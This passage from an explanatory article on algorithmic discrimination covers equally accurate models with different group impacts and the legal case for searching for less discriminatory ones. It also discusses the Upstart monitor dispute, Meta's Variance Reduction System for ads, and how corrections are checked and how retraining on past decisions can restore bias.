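| Selected from group A | 300 | 280 |
| Selected from group B | 210 | 230 |
| **Ratio of selection rates** | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Selected people who would do well | 240 + 168 = 408 | 224 + 184 = 408 |
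| Suitable people rejected | 110 + 132 = 242 | 126 + 116 = 242 |

Each model makes 102 bad selections and 242 bad rejections, but some of these errors affect different people. Model 1 might give higher scores for unbroken employment, and Model 2 for a good work sample. If both facts predict performance equally well, a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either model and may never notice the difference in impact. Computer scientists call the existence of such equally accurate but different models model multiplicity. It occurs because an imperfect model can usually be changed so that its mistakes affect different people without increasing in number.

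Group A gets at least 20 fewer places if the employer chooses Model 2. An applicant who misses out as a result could object that the employer chose the model for its effect on a group. Black and colleagues answer that no individual decision depends on race, because the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone. They distinguish this from the college admissions policies that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023, which used race to decide between individual applicants. Federal agencies have since come to oppose disparate impact rules, so an employer can't assume that the agencies will accept this distinction.

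### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers already try many combinations of inputs and settings to find the most accurate model. Black and colleagues propose that developers also record the gap between groups for each version and, among versions of similar accuracy, choose the one with the smallest gap. Adding that measurement to an automated search over settings costs little. Collecting new kinds of data costs more, but may pay for itself if it makes the model more accurate.

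"Less Discriminatory Algorithms" argues that before a company uses a model that affects jobs, housing or credit, the law should require it to make a reasonable search for an equally accurate model that discriminates less. The company would also have to record why it stopped searching. This seems fairer than leaving the search to a rejected applicant, who has neither the data nor the model.

A search for less discriminatory models is likely to lead to a dispute over accuracy, as it did at Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. Upstart voluntarily accepted an independent monitor, who found that its model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than White ones. The monitor tried every subset of the model's inputs and various settings, and found several less discriminatory versions whose performance was within the margin of uncertainty around the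 original model's. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it.

Upstart's objection could be sound, because a model can fall within a margin of uncertainty and still be slightly worse, and even a small loss of accuracy costs money over a large number of loans. But the company could test this by running both models on the same past loans, which would measure the difference more precisely than two separate estimates. The process took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

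#### What a search can achieve

Companies sometimes defend a disparity as necessary for accuracy. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that the trade-off between accuracy and reducing disparity is unavoidable only for models that are already very accurate. In the simplest form of their measure, a model's usefulness is the share of suitable people it selects minus the share of unsuitable people it selects.

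In the example, a perfect model would select 350 people from group A and 300 from group B, and score 1. Also selecting 50 unsuitable people from group B would close the gap. There are 1,350 unsuitable applicants, so the score would fall by 50/1,350, to 0.963. In principle, any model that scores 0.963 or less therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no gap. Models 1 and 2 both score 408/650 − 102/1,350 = 0.55, far below that limit.

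Despite this proof, a company may not be able to build the alternative, because doing so might require knowing in advance who will do well. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but that getting very close to it is feasible if the company fully knows the population it selects from. The difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model therefore doesn't excuse a company from looking for a less discriminatory one.

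The researchers then tried a simple search on two public datasets. They retrained the same kind of model up to 100 times on random samples of the training data, picked the version with the smallest gap on a second set of data, and tested that version on a third. On a large dataset about incomes, the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model and by 1 to 2 points for two others. One of those two became slightly more useful and the other slightly less. On a small credit dataset where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

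The third set of data matters because the smallest of 100 measured gaps is partly luck. If 100 models had the same true gap, and each measurement had a standard error of one point, the best would appear to beat the average by about 2.5 points. The version that the search picked also had the smallest gap on new data in 30% to 73% of searches using the income data, but in less than 2% of those using the credit data. A careful company will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for this, while Black and colleagues would let a court treat a rejected model as possible evidence against the company. The two positions are compatible if the court considers only what the company could have known when it chose.

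A lender doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. This problem, called selective labels, makes it harder to establish that two models are equally accurate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test, which accounts for these missing outcomes, for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test assumes at the start that none exists, so an inconclusive result on a small dataset would not prove that the company had no such alternative.

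### Thresholds and Meta's advertisements

An organisation that can't retrain a model can still change how it uses the scores. Lowering the threshold for everyone often narrows the relative gap between groups, but an employer then has to interview more people. Separate thresholds for each group could produce any ratio the employer wanted, but the 1991 amendments to Title VII prohibit different cutoff scores by race or sex.

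Meta has corrected its advertising system with a related method that adjusts bids instead of thresholds. In June 2022 it settled a federal complaint that its housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other traits. It paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

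The system works in four steps:

1. It calculates each group's share of all advertisements that Meta recently showed to the target audience.
2. It calculates each group's share of the showings of this particular advertisement.
3. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the total. If men and women should each account for 50% but men account for 60%, this "variance" is (10 + 10)/2 = 10%.
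4. It raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the shares closer together.

If ad quality is ignored, raising a bid by a fifth increases an advertisement's value in the auction from 2 cents to 2.4 cents, so it wins more often. The software that decides whether to raise a bid receives a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or sex. It can change how often the ad is shown to each group only because the summary contains some information about those traits.

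Meta met its official targets from May to August 2024. Among housing advertisements shown more than 1,000 times, 95.1% had a variance by sex of 10% or less, against a target of 91.7%. For estimated race, 85.5% did, against a target of 81%. Guidehouse, a firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, reported these results in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). It recalculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so it couldn't fully check the underlying data.

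Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same advertisements with and without a "housing" label, which switches the system on. Because Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements, they advertised products such as hair care and golf instead. The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests without the system and was below 10% every time with it. The variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests even without the system.

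The group that missed out varied by advertisement. Black users received 60% to 65% of the showings of the hair advertisement without the system and about 43% with it, close to their estimated share of the audience's showings. When the researchers labelled the same advertisement as a job or credit offer, Black users still received 55% to 60%. The voluntary extension therefore seems much weaker, although this comparison used only one advertisement.

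Advertisements with the system also reached 9.8% fewer people on average across all 36 pairs, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair advertisement, both groups saw it less. Philosophers call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without anybody gaining. Levelling down in a housing campaign would mean that fewer people in every group hear about a home.

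The official measure can't detect this because it counts showings, not people. Showing an advertisement once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. The measure also gives every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% of campaigns, as the race target would permit, could leave 79% of showings uncorrected. They do not show that Meta exempts its largest campaigns in this way.

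They also tried dividing a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Advertisers often can't do this themselves, since they may not know their audience's race and Meta has rejected job advertisements aimed at one sex. Meta could divide the budget for them, but an explicit division by race might be harder to defend legally than an adjustment that never uses a person's race directly.

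### Checking a correction

A correction needs testing on people whose files were not used to build or choose the new model. A good method is to run the old and new models on the same new applicants while only one model affects decisions. Suppose that, among 1,000 applicants from group B, the new model selects 30 people whom the old one rejects, and rejects 10 whom the old one selects. Group B's selection rate rises by two percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.2. If the employer instead found the same rise by comparing 1,000 applicants from before the change with 1,000 different applicants from after it, the interval would run from about −1.6 to 5.6, and the employer couldn't tell whether the selection rate had improved.

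The correction may disadvantage other groups, as it did parents in Amsterdam. Combinations of traits also need checking. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave a bias against women with a migration background. These checks are imprecise when groups are small. If 2,000 applicants are split evenly among eight combinations, each has 250 people, and a selection rate of 25% has a margin of error of more than five percentage points.

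**Final decisions** can undo a correction to the scores if recruiters follow the program's recommendations more often for one group than the other. If they invite 90% of the people Model 2 recommends from group A and 80% of those from group B, the ratio falls from 0.82 to 0.73, close to Model 1's ratio.

The old process should keep handling a random share of cases for a while. Amsterdam's model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. Before the test, the organisation should also decide which measure it will use, how large a gap would make it act, and who can stop the system. Otherwise it could pick whichever measure looks best afterwards.

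Repeated checks are necessary because applicants and models change. Smart Check looked fair by nationality before its launch but not in the pilot. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use. It still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive traits, which was the result before the pilot.

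### How old decisions can restore a bias

A corrected system can become biased again when its developer retrains it on past decisions. For example, suppose an agency investigates 2,000 benefit claims a year. Groups A and B submit the same number of claims, and 10% of each group's claims contain errors. The agency's old model assigned 1,500 investigations to group A and 500 to group B. The agency corrects this imbalance for a year, then retrains the model on all its records. The new model divides the investigations in proportion to the number of errors on file for each group.

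| | Visits to A | Visits to B | Errors found in A | Errors found in B | Total on file, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,500 | 500 | 150 | 50 | 150 and 50 |
| Corrected year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 250 and 150 |
| After retraining | 1,250 | 750 | 125 | 75 | 375 and 225 |
| Following year | 1,250 | 750 | 125 | 75 | 500 and 300 |

Group A again receives 62.5% of the visits, although both groups make errors equally often. The proportion never returns to half, because each year's visits produce the records used to assign the next year's. Every recorded error is real, so checking the records one by one would not reveal the problem.

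The agency could avoid this problem here by dividing each group's errors by its number of visits, which gives 10% for both groups. That works only if investigators choose claims the same way in both groups, so investigating a small random sample of claims every year is safer.

In hiring, the same process can hide a mistake indefinitely. An employer discovers that its program wrongly favours a type of applicant by hiring some of them, but if the program wrongly rejects a type of applicant, the employer never sees them work. The next model then has no examples from which to learn that they would have done well. An employer that retrains its program therefore needs to keep interviewing a few randomly chosen people whom the program rejected, and hire the good ones.
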